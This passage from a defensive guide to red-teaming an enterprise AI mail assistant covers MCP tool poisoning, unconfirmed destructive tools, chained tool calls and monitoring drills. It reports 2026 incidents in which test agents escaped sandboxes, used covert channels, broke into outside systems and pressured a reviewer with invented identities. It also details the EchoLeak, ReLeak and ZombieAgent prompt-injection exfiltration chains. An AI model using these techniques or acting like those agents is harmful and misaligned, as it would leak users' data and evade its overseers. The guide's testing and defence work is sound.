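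*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025) tried this with tools from more than 45 real servers, and the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across the models tested. The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool description from one server makes the model change the recipient of an email it sends through another server's tool.

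To test for this, the company can connect a harmless server to a copy of the assistant. The server might offer a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to copy a test address into every email. An employee then asks the assistant to send an ordinary message, and the tester checks the outgoing queue for the test address. Searching the log for calls to the currency converter wouldn't reveal the problem, because the assistant can follow the description without calling the tool. The company needs this test even if the assistant has resisted instructions in tool results, since Sakib and colleagues found that models can resist instructions in either tool results or tool descriptions and still obey them in the other.

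Some servers on the open internet may already contain such instructions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a July 2026 audit of 414 servers flagged 47 for tool poisoning.

Descriptions can also mislead without any attacker. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tool descriptions with code on 2,214 servers. The model flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%) as inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. According to its description, one tool would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order at once. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service.

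The true share may be lower. In a hand-checked sample, the method wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions. If it made errors at the same rate in the full collection, about 600 of the 1,907 flags would be false alarms. That would still leave about 1,300 tools that don't match their descriptions.

A tester who can get a copy of the server can run each tool on an isolated machine, record which files it changes and which connections it opens, and compare the results with the tool's description. If someone else hosts the server, the tester can only send canaries and watch where they turn up. MCP lets servers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are optional and nobody verifies them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of tools in a random sample of 400 servers lacked these labels.

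### Changes after approval

A tool may change after it passes testing. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) used 89 days of records from the official MCP registry to test a policy of rechecking only the servers that change most often. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

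Most changes are harmless, so the company mainly needs to know when an update gives a tool more power. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) looked for such updates in 604 releases of 39 server packages. In one, a tool for running commands gained an input that selects which program interprets them. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check. But a company rule that blocks dangerous commands in one interpreter may miss the same command written for another. The paper found at least 76 changes that added or widened an input of this kind without breaking old calls, most of them in a handful of servers.

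The team also examined eight MCP clients and scanners in September 2026, partly by running them and partly by reading code or documentation. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve a tool again after it was widened. A company can copy their test by approving a file-reading tool on a test server, widening its inputs mid-session, and checking whether the assistant can use the wider version before anyone has approved it.

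The strictest remedy is to store a hash of each tool's whole definition, including its description, and ask for approval again after any change. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, this would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, compared with 1,197 if only the list of inputs were hashed. The team's own rule requires approval only when an update widens the inputs or the checker can't determine whether it does, which would have meant 645 new approvals. None of these methods detects a server that changes what a tool does while its description and inputs stay the same, so the canary tests need repeating as well.

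### Confirmation steps

In MCP, the host can show its own prompt asking the user to confirm a dangerous action, or the server can send a question for the host to display. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found that each side often leaves confirmation to the other. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation of their own. Of the 41 open-source hosts and developer kits they examined, 32 don't ask by default.

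The team then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 finished applications among those hosts. In 61% of the pairings, the tool call would run without a person's approval. This figure counts every application equally, however many people use it. Adding seven closed-source products, assessed from their documentation, lowers it to 48%.

Some tools appear to require the user's confirmation but only require an input stating that the user has confirmed, which the model can fill in itself. Yao and colleagues gave five low-cost models a routine request to delete one note, and planted an instruction to delete another. When the planted text didn't mention the confirmation input, the models tried to delete the second note from the protected server 169 times and succeeded 127 times, each time by supplying the confirmation themselves.

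The mail assistant's button needs more than a check that it appears. The tester should:

- press cancel and check that nothing reaches the outgoing queue;
- change the draft after approval, to see whether the new version goes out under the old approval;
- approve one of two waiting messages and check that the other stays put;
- write to a staff mailing list that has outside members, since its address looks internal;
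- run the assistant on a schedule with nobody present, when it should refuse to send outside the company.

The tester should also compare what the button shows with what the software is about to send. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, all but one of the hosts showed short summaries by default, which could hide details such as a tool's inputs. An employee who sees only "Send reply to supplier?" cannot see that the address has changed.

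Asking for approval more often helps only partly, because people who see constant prompts stop reading them. Yao and colleagues calculate that if applications prompted for every tool without a label marking it safe, the share of unapproved pairings would fall from 61% to 5%. But prompts would also appear for 83% of pairings with tools that only looked destructive, up from 33%. The company can measure how carefully people read prompts by giving a few employees 20 messages to approve, two of them with the wrong recipient, and counting how many errors they catch.

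### Sequences of allowed calls

A mail assistant is allowed to open a contract because the employee using it is allowed to. It is also allowed to create a calendar event, paste text into the description and invite a guest. Each of these calls passes its own permission check. But if the assistant pastes in the contract and the guest works at another company, the calendar software emails the text outside the company without the employee seeing a confirmation button.

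*STAC* (2025) builds attacks in which every tool call except the last is harmless by itself, and runs each attack in a test environment to confirm that it works. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work in which such combinations succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Nobody can try every sequence. With 8 tools there are 8 single calls, 8² = 64 ordered pairs and 8³ = 512 ordered triples, which makes 584 sequences of up to three calls. With 20 tools and up to five calls, the total is

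20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 3,368,420.

The Dreadnode agent that attacked Llama 4 Scout made 43 tries a minute. At that speed, trying each of these tool sequences once would take 54 days. That estimate counts only which tools the assistant calls and in what order, not the inputs to each call. With 8 tools, there are 584 sequences of up to three calls. If each tool has ten inputs worth trying, there are 518,480.

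The tester can choose sequences more sensibly by starting from a harm and working backwards. *X-AgentRed* (2026) automates this with a map of 914 tools and 29,367 links between them. For the mail assistant, a person can do it by hand. If the harm is a contract reaching an outsider, the tester lists every tool that can reach outsiders, then works out which calls could pass the contract to one of them. This quickly identifies the calendar invitation as a possible route.

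### Checking the rules instead of the sequences

Testers don't need sampling to rule out some harms, because a rule in the software can exclude every sequence of actions that leads to them. Suppose the company bars the assistant from sending anything outside after it opens a confidential document, until the employee starts a new session. The software marks the session when the assistant opens such a document. The tester then checks four statements.

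1. A new session starts without any confidential text, including in saved notes.
2. Every call that returns confidential text sets the mark.
3. No call removes the mark.
4. While the mark is set, every call that could reach an outsider fails.

If all four are true, no sequence of tool calls, however long, can send out confidential text that the assistant has opened. Opening the text sets the mark, the mark stays, and every later attempt to send something outside fails. With 20 tools, testers therefore need to try each tool with and without the mark, which is 40 combinations (with several inputs each) instead of more than three million sequences.

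The argument depends on the list being complete. If nobody realised that a calendar invitation can reach an outsider, the tester would not have checked it against the fourth statement, and the contract would still get out. So it's still worth running some sequences to look for routes that the rules don't cover.

A rule about permissions can work in the same way when several agents share a task. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a group of agents handling complaints to a government office. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to pay a refund. Under their rule, an agent can hand on only permissions it has itself. The agents handling the complaint have no permission to pay, so no series of handovers can produce the refund, whatever the attachment contains. But they also point out that two agents can each stay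 within their own spending limits and together exceed the organisation's, so a rule that limits a total has to count across all the agents.

The code that enforces a rule can still be wrong. Ameur and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove that if no single update widens a tool's authority, no series of updates does. The proof assumes the program that checks each update makes no mistakes. When they tested an earlier version of that program on 330 updates that did widen authority, it silently accepted 27. They fixed the two gaps responsible, which they might not have found if they had relied on the proof alone.

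### A five-phase method and a consumer agent

Darapaneni and colleagues, whose book appeared as a preprint in October 2026, also set out a method for red-teaming agents in five phases.

- **Capability probing:** testers look for undeclared tools and for combinations that give the agent abilities nobody listed.
- **Boundary testing:** they try to exceed the agent's limits on authority, data, resources and time.
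- **Multi-step chains:** they plant something, trigger it and trace how it spreads from step to step and agent to agent.
- **Tool-call fuzzing:** they send malformed, extreme, injected and simultaneous inputs.
- **Control validation:** they attack the safeguards themselves, including filters, automatic cut-offs and the people who approve actions.

The method has a useful rule that testers should report a second finding when they can't tell from the system's records how an attack worked. None of its phases includes comparing the permissions a tool has with the ones it needs, so testers who follow the method should add that step.

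The method has no results from a real product. Its trial is a four-to-six-hour student exercise on a simulated version of the complaints system. The method makes a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet that it finds more problems than other methods.

A commercial assessment of a real consumer assistant followed a similar course. In a 2026 article on Mondaq, a site for legal and professional commentary, the testers write that they started from the ordinary chat window and gained lasting, complete control of the backend, the computing environment in which the agent ran. The agent itself carried out much of the attack. It was configured to be resourceful, and it looked for ways around the restrictions it met. Its safety rules were in a text file it could edit, so the testers removed them. They then had it write a message designed to hijack another user's assistant.

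The testers are describing their own commercial work, so they have an interest in making it sound necessary. They don't name the product or say how many assessments ended less dramatically, so nobody can check the account or work out how common such failures are. Still, the weakness is easy to test for. On an isolated copy of the mail assistant, a tester can use an ordinary employee's account to ask it to change its system prompt, tool list and permissions. The surrounding software should block all three changes, even if the model complies with the request.

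## Testing the system where it is deployed

Testing a copy of the mail assistant is a good substitute for testing the real one only if their settings match. The same model can pass a test in one product and fail it in another, because the system prompt, filters, permissions and people around it all affect what an attack can achieve.

OpenAI measured this effect after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The agents ran without the system prompt and harness (the software around the model) that customers get. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same hacking problems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ChatGPT's production prompt and harness can cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI doesn't give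 the rates themselves, and "can" suggests the reduction was not always so large. Even so, a result for the bare model would be a poor guide to how the product behaves. A company that builds its own product on the same model can't rely on ChatGPT's result either, because its prompt and harness are different.

### The same attacks under production settings

The tester first puts together a core set of perhaps 60 attacks. It contains every attack that has worked on the assistant, some that nearly worked, and a few for each attack surface, including planted emails and direct tool calls. The tester runs the attacks that are prompts against the provider's bare model, then runs the whole set against the product with its live settings.

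If an attack works on the model but fails in the product, something around the model stopped it. The tester can find out what by switching off one layer at a time in a copy of the product. Otherwise the company may later remove that layer without knowing that it blocked the attack. If an attack works only in the product, the likely cause is something the company added, such as an instruction to be as accommodating as possible.

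| Setting | How it can change the result | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Encouraging the model to act can turn a refusal into a tool call | Uses the live prompt, word for word |
| Language | Safeguards may be weaker in some languages | Translates the core set into every language staff use |
| User's role | The same attack reaches more data from a director's account | Runs the set as an intern, a manager and an administrator |
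| Filters | They may stop the attack, or stop ordinary work | Leaves them on and records what they block |
| Rate limits | They reduce the number of tries | Checks whether the limit still holds across several devices |
| Account rules | A suspension ends the attack early | Keeps attacking until the suspension and counts the attempts |
| Monitoring | Staff may interrupt an attack that takes days | Plants an attack and times the reaction |
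| Human review | A reviewer may refuse the action | Puts test cases in the reviewer's normal queue |

Results in one language sometimes carry over to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training was only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks transferred surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team doesn't assume this holds for languages with less training text, so a company with an office in Tallinn should run the core set in Estonian.

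Suspending accounts is less effective when an attacker can easily get another one. If the system flags every try and suspends the account after 20, an attack that works 1% of the time has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). On a public product with free accounts, an attacker can open 15 accounts and make 300 tries, which raises the chance to 95%. An employee attacking their company's mail assistant has only one account, so the chance stays at about 18%, and they would have to explain the suspension to a manager.

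### Servers, bills and delays

The servers, accounts and networks around the model need an ordinary penetration test. Some flaws in these systems expose conversations without any attack on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper reconstructed encrypted replies from token lengths. Only a more secure way of sending the data could fix this.

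After Microsoft's team found the outdated video software, the developers installed a secure version and moved the program into an isolated environment without access to network resources. A retest should check the two repairs separately. The tester can check the update by sending the malicious file to the new version. To check the isolation, the tester can put the old version in a copy of the isolated environment and send the file again. If the isolation works, it may also limit the damage from the next flaw in the program.

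Resource exhaustion tests measure how much money and time an attacker can waste. An agent can be expensive to run because the model reads the whole context again at every step. Suppose the context starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *k* more. Over *n* steps, the model reads

*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

With *c* = 2,000 and *k* = 1,000, a task of four steps takes 14,000 tokens and a task of 40 steps takes 860,000, so a task with ten times as many steps uses about 61 times as many tokens. Providers may charge less for text the model has recently read, so the tester should check the actual bill. A limit on requests per minute doesn't help much, because either task counts as one request.

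The tester needs the provider's permission, a copy of the system and a firm spending limit. One test account asks for a summary of an email that contains instructions for a long, pointless task. Meanwhile, five other test accounts each send an ordinary request every minute. The tester records the cost of the long task, how much longer the other accounts wait, and how soon response times return to normal after the task ends. The tester then repeats the test with 10 long tasks at once, and again with 50. The company can use the results to set a cap on tokens, tool calls or money per task. The tester should also check what happens to a task that reaches the cap before it finishes.

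Overload can also weaken security. Some systems skip a filter that takes too long to respond, so that users don't have to wait. The tester should slow the filter down in the copy and resend a prompt that it normally blocks. If the prompt gets through, an attacker could bypass the filter by overloading it.

### Whether anyone notices

To test the monitoring, the tester plants a proven attack in a test account, such as an email that makes the assistant send a canary to an outside address the company owns. Only one manager knows in advance. The tester notes when the message leaves, when the log records it, when an alert appears, when a person opens the alert and when that person stops the assistant. The longest gap between these times shows what to fix. The log should identify the email, the user, the tool call and the model version, or staff can't trace the attack.

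At OpenAI, people saw warning signs weeks before anyone stopped the agents. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages through an improvised channel. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, and the security team fixed several faults. The people leading the response didn't know about the messages, and testing resumed. An alert on July 19 led to the discovery of the break-in at Hugging Face. A test that ended when an alert appeared would not have revealed that warnings were failing to reach the people leading the response.

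OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July may have given less warning, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

The tester should compare the assistant's own record with the logs of the mail server, calendar and login system. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and keeping other records where the agent can't change them. Mitiga has an interest in companies buying more monitoring, but the advice is sound because an assistant's summary can leave out a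 message it sent.

The company should then rehearse its response, first in a discussion and then in a live drill on the copy. At any hour, someone has to be able to switch off sending, cancel the assistant's logins, preserve the logs and find everyone who received a message. The tester puts ten messages in the queue before the drill and checks whether any are sent after the stop command. A separate switch for each tool helps, because staff may hesitate to shut down the whole assistant over one suspicious email. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The mail assistant's company could adopt the same rule and time the drill against it.

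### What should trigger a retest

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and data. The schedule below is reasonable for the mail assistant, but its intervals are a matter of judgement, and an assistant that could make payments would need shorter ones.

| Trigger | Tests to repeat | When |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | Core set, planted emails, tool tests, and the plan for user prompts from the fixed attacks onward | Before staff get the new model |
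| Someone edits the system prompt or a filter | Core set and 300 ordinary requests | Before the edit goes live |
| The company adds a tool, or a tool gains a function | Permission checks, poisoned descriptions and ways for text to leave the company | Before anyone switches it on |
| The company fine-tunes the model again | Core set, comparison with the previous version, attempts to extract training emails | Before release |
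| The company adds a document store or changes the search program | Retrieval tests and canaries between accounts | Before staff can search it |
| Staff begin using a new language or giving the assistant a new kind of task | Core set, translated or extended | Within two weeks |
| The assistant causes an incident, or someone publishes an attack that might work on it | That attack in ten new wordings | Within three working days |
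| Nothing appears to have changed | Core set each month; planted attack and stop drill each quarter; penetration test and skilled attackers each year | On fixed dates |

The last row is necessary because the provider may change a filter or a default setting without telling customers. The company can ask for a fixed model version and send the same few prompts every day to see whether the replies suddenly change. It should also compare each result with the last full test, because ten edits to the prompt may do serious damage together even if each makes a negligible difference.

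Repairs also count as changes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that they can introduce new risks. For example, if the company fixes a leak by having the assistant show every document to a reviewer, the reviewer may see salaries.

Decisions about risk need reviewing when a model becomes more capable, even if the test setup stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to judge it acceptable to let agents use the open internet during certain hacking tests. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

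### Bug bounties, public exercises and monitoring

No test before release can include everything that real users and attackers will try. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report, can find some that its own testers missed. Public exercises and production monitoring find other problems.

| Method | Who uses or attacks the system | What it can see | What it can't see |
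|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Staff and hired testers | Internal logs, and attacks too dangerous to try on the live system | How people will really use the product; later changes |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders who want the reward | Unusual flaws in the finished product | Flaws outside the rules or not worth the reward; how often a failure occurs |
| Public exercise | Volunteers with varied backgrounds | Harms that depend on language, culture or everyday use | Private data and permissions; attacks that take months |
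| Production monitoring | Real users and attackers | What actually happens, and how often | Anything the logs leave out; attacks nobody has tried yet |

A bounty for an AI product needs clearer rules than one for ordinary software, because a reported prompt may fail when the company tries it. The rules could require the prompt to work in at least 3 of 20 attempts and to cause a listed harm, such as revealing another user's document. The company should also promise not to suspend or sue people who stay within the rules. Participants in the mail assistant's bounty would need a copy of the assistant with invented employees and emails. If nobody reports anything, the company can't tell whether the assistant is secure or nobody tried hard.

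Supporters of public red teaming argue that a company's own testers are too few and too similar. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists three criticisms of in-house teams. They may know too much about what they are testing, they tend to use the developer's categories of harm, and they may lack people from the places where the product will be used. Small companies may have no team able to do this work.

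The paper describes three exercises from 2024 that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised with public bodies. Any adult living in the United States could enter the first, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, invent travel facts or reveal film and television spoilers. The organisers selected a group from the 30 highest-scoring participants to attack office software in person for the second exercise. The third, with Singapore's media development authority, covered bias in nine countries and languages.

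Kennedy and colleagues argue that most countries or regions that develop AI could run such exercises. But several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence. Their paper describes how the exercises worked without reporting how many failures the public found or how many of those a professional team would have missed. It therefore shows that the exercises are feasible, but not that they work better than the alternatives. Opening an exercise to everyone doesn't make the participants representative, because people with spare time and an interest in AI are more likely to enrol. Volunteers may also see disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues want professional testers to have mental health support and to be able to stop when they need to, and volunteers need at least as much.

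A national exercise is better suited to testing the provider's model than to testing one company's mail assistant. The company could still run a small version by inviting 20 employees from different departments to spend an afternoon testing the assistant on invented inboxes. An accountant may notice that the assistant confuses two kinds of invoice, an error that a security specialist would probably overlook.

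### The test environment as a deployment of its own

Testers often turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do without them. The test environment then has to prevent any harm to outsiders. In 2026, three organisations reported that their test environments had failed to stop agents from acting against real systems or people.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work isolated from the internet. Without being directed to by anyone, they got around the controls, communicated through unapproved channels, and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained limited private data. After OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations'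 systems in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but it had been left on because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of an alert on July 28, but the behaviour had begun on July 25.

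Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 8% of runs at AISI and 0.004% at Anthropic. These figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted break-ins. AISI's runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and used what an earlier agent had left online. Of the 10 AISI runs with unsanctioned behaviour, 9 used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs. Both organisations reported on their own runs, though Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate its incidents.

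The incidents and the guidance that followed support seven checks.

1. **Isolate the network.** The environment should have no internet access by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows one outside connection, to the model's own interface, and has the tester verify the settings before every evaluation. The tester shouldn't rely on a partner's assurance.
2. **Use dummy credentials.** Passwords and keys inside the environment should open only test accounts and expire quickly. Anthropic keeps the keys to the model's interface outside it. A canary password that opens nothing can raise an alert if anyone tries to use it.
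3. **Limit what can leave.** If a test needs the internet, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for all traffic.
4. **State the limits as instructions.** Anthropic now wants prompts to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. AISI's prompt named systems that were off limits, but OpenAI notes that it didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet.
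5. **Check that the task is possible.** On the message board that OpenAI's agents had improvised, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This check isn't enough on its own, because some of AISI's agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task.
6. **Supervise the test live.** A monitor that knows the limits should watch the agent's actions and network traffic, and be able to end the run. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, then alerts a person.
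7. **Test the stop procedure.** The staff should stop a harmless run, confirm that no process or connection survives, and time how long it takes.

Instructions in the prompt can't replace the other checks. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and could then resume most of its evaluations.

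Most tests of the mail assistant are much less dangerous than these hacking exercises. A more likely accident is that a test email reaches a real customer. The company should therefore test with invented contacts, a calendar that can't send invitations, and a mail server that accepts every message but delivers none. Before the first attack, the tester has the assistant email an outside address that the company owns, then confirms that nothing arrives. If a test needs real delivery, the tester can permit that one address. If a message escapes, the tester stops the run and saves the logs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American agencies want the monitors, logs, outbound limits and shutdown controls checked before any agent restarts. The mail assistant's testers should do the same.

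## Testing attacks that cross several surfaces

In a sealed test environment, the mail assistant's testers can run every step of the attack that worries the company most. A stranger sends an email. Two days later, an employee asks about a project, and the assistant reads the email along with a confidential contract. Its reply contains a link whose address includes a line from the contract, so opening the link sends that line to the stranger.

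Every part of the system could pass its own test here. The spam filter let through an email that contained no malware, the document store released a file the employee was allowed to read, and the browser performed its normal function of opening a web address.

The attack works because each handover between parts depends on an assumption that nobody checked. When the inbox passes the email to the model, the company assumes mail that is safe for a person to read is also safe for the assistant. When the document store releases the contract, the company assumes the employee wanted it, but a permission check only establishes who is asking, not whose instructions led to the request. When the reply reaches the browser, the company assumes it is only text for someone to read.

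### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

The best documented chain of this kind is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Aim's researchers took about three months to work out how Copilot was built, according to Fortune (2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question.

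The attack began with an email that had to get past a classifier trained to catch prompt injections. The researchers wrote the instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the recipient asked about something else. To make this likely, the researchers sent one long email with sections on many common office subjects and repeated the instructions in each.

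Once Copilot had the email in its context, it followed the email's instruction to find the most sensitive information in that context and put it in a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual Markdown syntax, so a link written in another Markdown form got through and could steal the data if the employee clicked it. The researchers then removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically.

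Another defence was the content security policy on Copilot's page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address given in a request was included. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request and the stolen data on to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources listed under the answer.

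| Handover | Assumption that failed | Separate test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to classifier | An injection looks like a command to an AI | Adaptive attacks on the classifier, worded as office requests |
| Mailbox to search results | A search returns only relevant mail | Plant one long email and count how many unrelated questions return it |
| Search results to model | The model only takes information from a stranger's email | Put a canary in a private file and look for it in the unfiltered reply |
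| Model to link filter | Links have one format | Send the filter every link format that the chat page can display |
| Chat page to outside servers | An approved site keeps requests to itself | Ask each approved site to fetch a page from the tester's server |
| Answer to employee | The listed sources are the ones Copilot used | Compare the list with the passages the model received |

The classifier and the link filter failed, but the content security policy and the Teams service worked as intended. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the Teams service as a tool for previews. Both the policy and the service would have passed a test against their own specifications.

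Separate tests might have found most of these flaws but still led the team to underrate them. A missed link format looks minor if it takes a click to exploit, and a preview service that fetches public pages looks harmless. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) says it treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data. This rule is sensible for handling reports, but it may leave one step in a chain unfixed until someone finds the rest.

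Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public announcement. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a one-sentence description. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

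EchoLeak was demonstrated on a live product, and no theft is known to have resulted. Ravia doesn't say how often the email worked. Aim had a commercial interest in the finding because it sold protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's repair and the severity score leave little doubt that the attack chain worked.

### New exits after the repair

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Copilot. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack started with a link that carried instructions to Copilot. While the answer was still appearing on the screen, the browser loaded an image whose address contained private data, and Microsoft's search engine Bing relayed the request to the attacker. TechRadar notes that the three flaws could do little harm separately.

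Aim's researchers, now at Cato Networks, returned to the same product, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more zero-click chains. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, all three began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection defences, but the data left by different routes. One used an image and Bing. Another had Copilot create a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software then visited. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, although the code environment was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft patched the three routes between September and November 2026.

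Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it blocks data theft through Markdown images deterministically, meaning its design guarantees that a particular attack can't succeed. The ReLeak image route shows that such a guarantee can be narrow. Even if a rule limiting images to approved sites is always enforced, it doesn't stop a leak when one of those sites forwards the request.

After the security company Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT add stolen data to a web address, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open only addresses exactly as it had received them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains how Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, got around this rule. The email supplied a ready-made address for each character, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. ChatGPT would have passed a test of OpenAI's rule, because it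 never changed an address.

After a repair, the tester should therefore also look for any other way for data to get from the model to an outside server.

### Finding and ranking the paths

The tester can turn the drawing of the mail assistant's data flows into a graph, with a point for each place that holds or processes information and an arrow for each transfer between them. The tester then marks the entry points where outsiders can write, the private data worth stealing and the exits where data can leave. A theft needs one of each, because the attacker's instructions and the private data both have to be in the model's context.

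Suppose the mail assistant has five entry points (emails, attachments, calendar invitations, uploads to the shared folder and linked web pages), four private sources (the inbox, documents, the calendar and saved notes) and five exits (outgoing mail, calendar invitations, images, links and shared files). There are then 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 paths to test. Testing each part separately takes only 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 tests, and the results can shorten the list of paths. If direct tests show that the browser can't load any outside image, even through an approved site, testers can remove the 20 paths that end in an image. A failed injection isn't enough reason to remove an entry point, since another wording may work.

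The company could also remove all 100 paths by never putting outsiders' text and private data in the same context. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation, and mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. But the separation would also prevent the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with the contract.

A rough rating of high, medium or low for harm and for ease is enough for the remaining paths. Harm depends on what the attacker gets and whether anyone can undo the damage. Ease depends on the access the attacker needs, how many steps have to work and whether the victim must do anything unusual. Published severity scores aren't a good substitute. SearchLeak got 10 out of 10 although the victim had to click a link, while EchoLeak, which needed no click, got 9.3. For the mail assistant, an email that steals a contract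 through an image ranks near the top, because it takes one message and the confirmation button never appears.

The tester then runs the highest-ranked paths from end to end, using planted emails, a real browser and a company-owned outside server to receive the canary. The test needs a real browser because a program that only reads the reply as text never loads the image, so it doesn't trigger the leak.

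For each run, the tester should record the last handover the attack reached. If the search program never returns the email, the tester can put it straight into the context and continue from there, as in the tests with planted documents.

### Removing one defence at a time

Switching off one layer in a copy of the product, as in the comparison of the bare model with the finished system, shows whether that layer stops attacks that the others miss. But removing only one layer at a time can hide the value of defences that stop the same attacks. Suppose the mail assistant has a filter that removes outside addresses from replies and a rule that stops the browser from loading outside images. With both on, none of 50 planted emails leaks anything. The same is true with either one off, because the other stops the leaks. With both off, 12 emails succeed. A company that tested only single removals might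 decide that neither defence was needed and drop both.

The tester should therefore remove defences in pairs as well. With six defences, there are 6 single removals and 15 pairs, or 21 runs besides the one with every defence on. An attacking model should get some time to adapt after each removal, since the existing attacks may leave out a technique only because the missing defence used to stop it.

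### Whether layers multiply

People often defend layered security with a multiplication. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks, then 10% pass the first, 10% of those pass the second and 10% of the remainder pass the third, which leaves

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is correct only if passing one layer does not change an attack's chance of passing the next. If the same 10% of attacks pass all three layers, 10% get through overall, and the second and third layers block no additional attacks.

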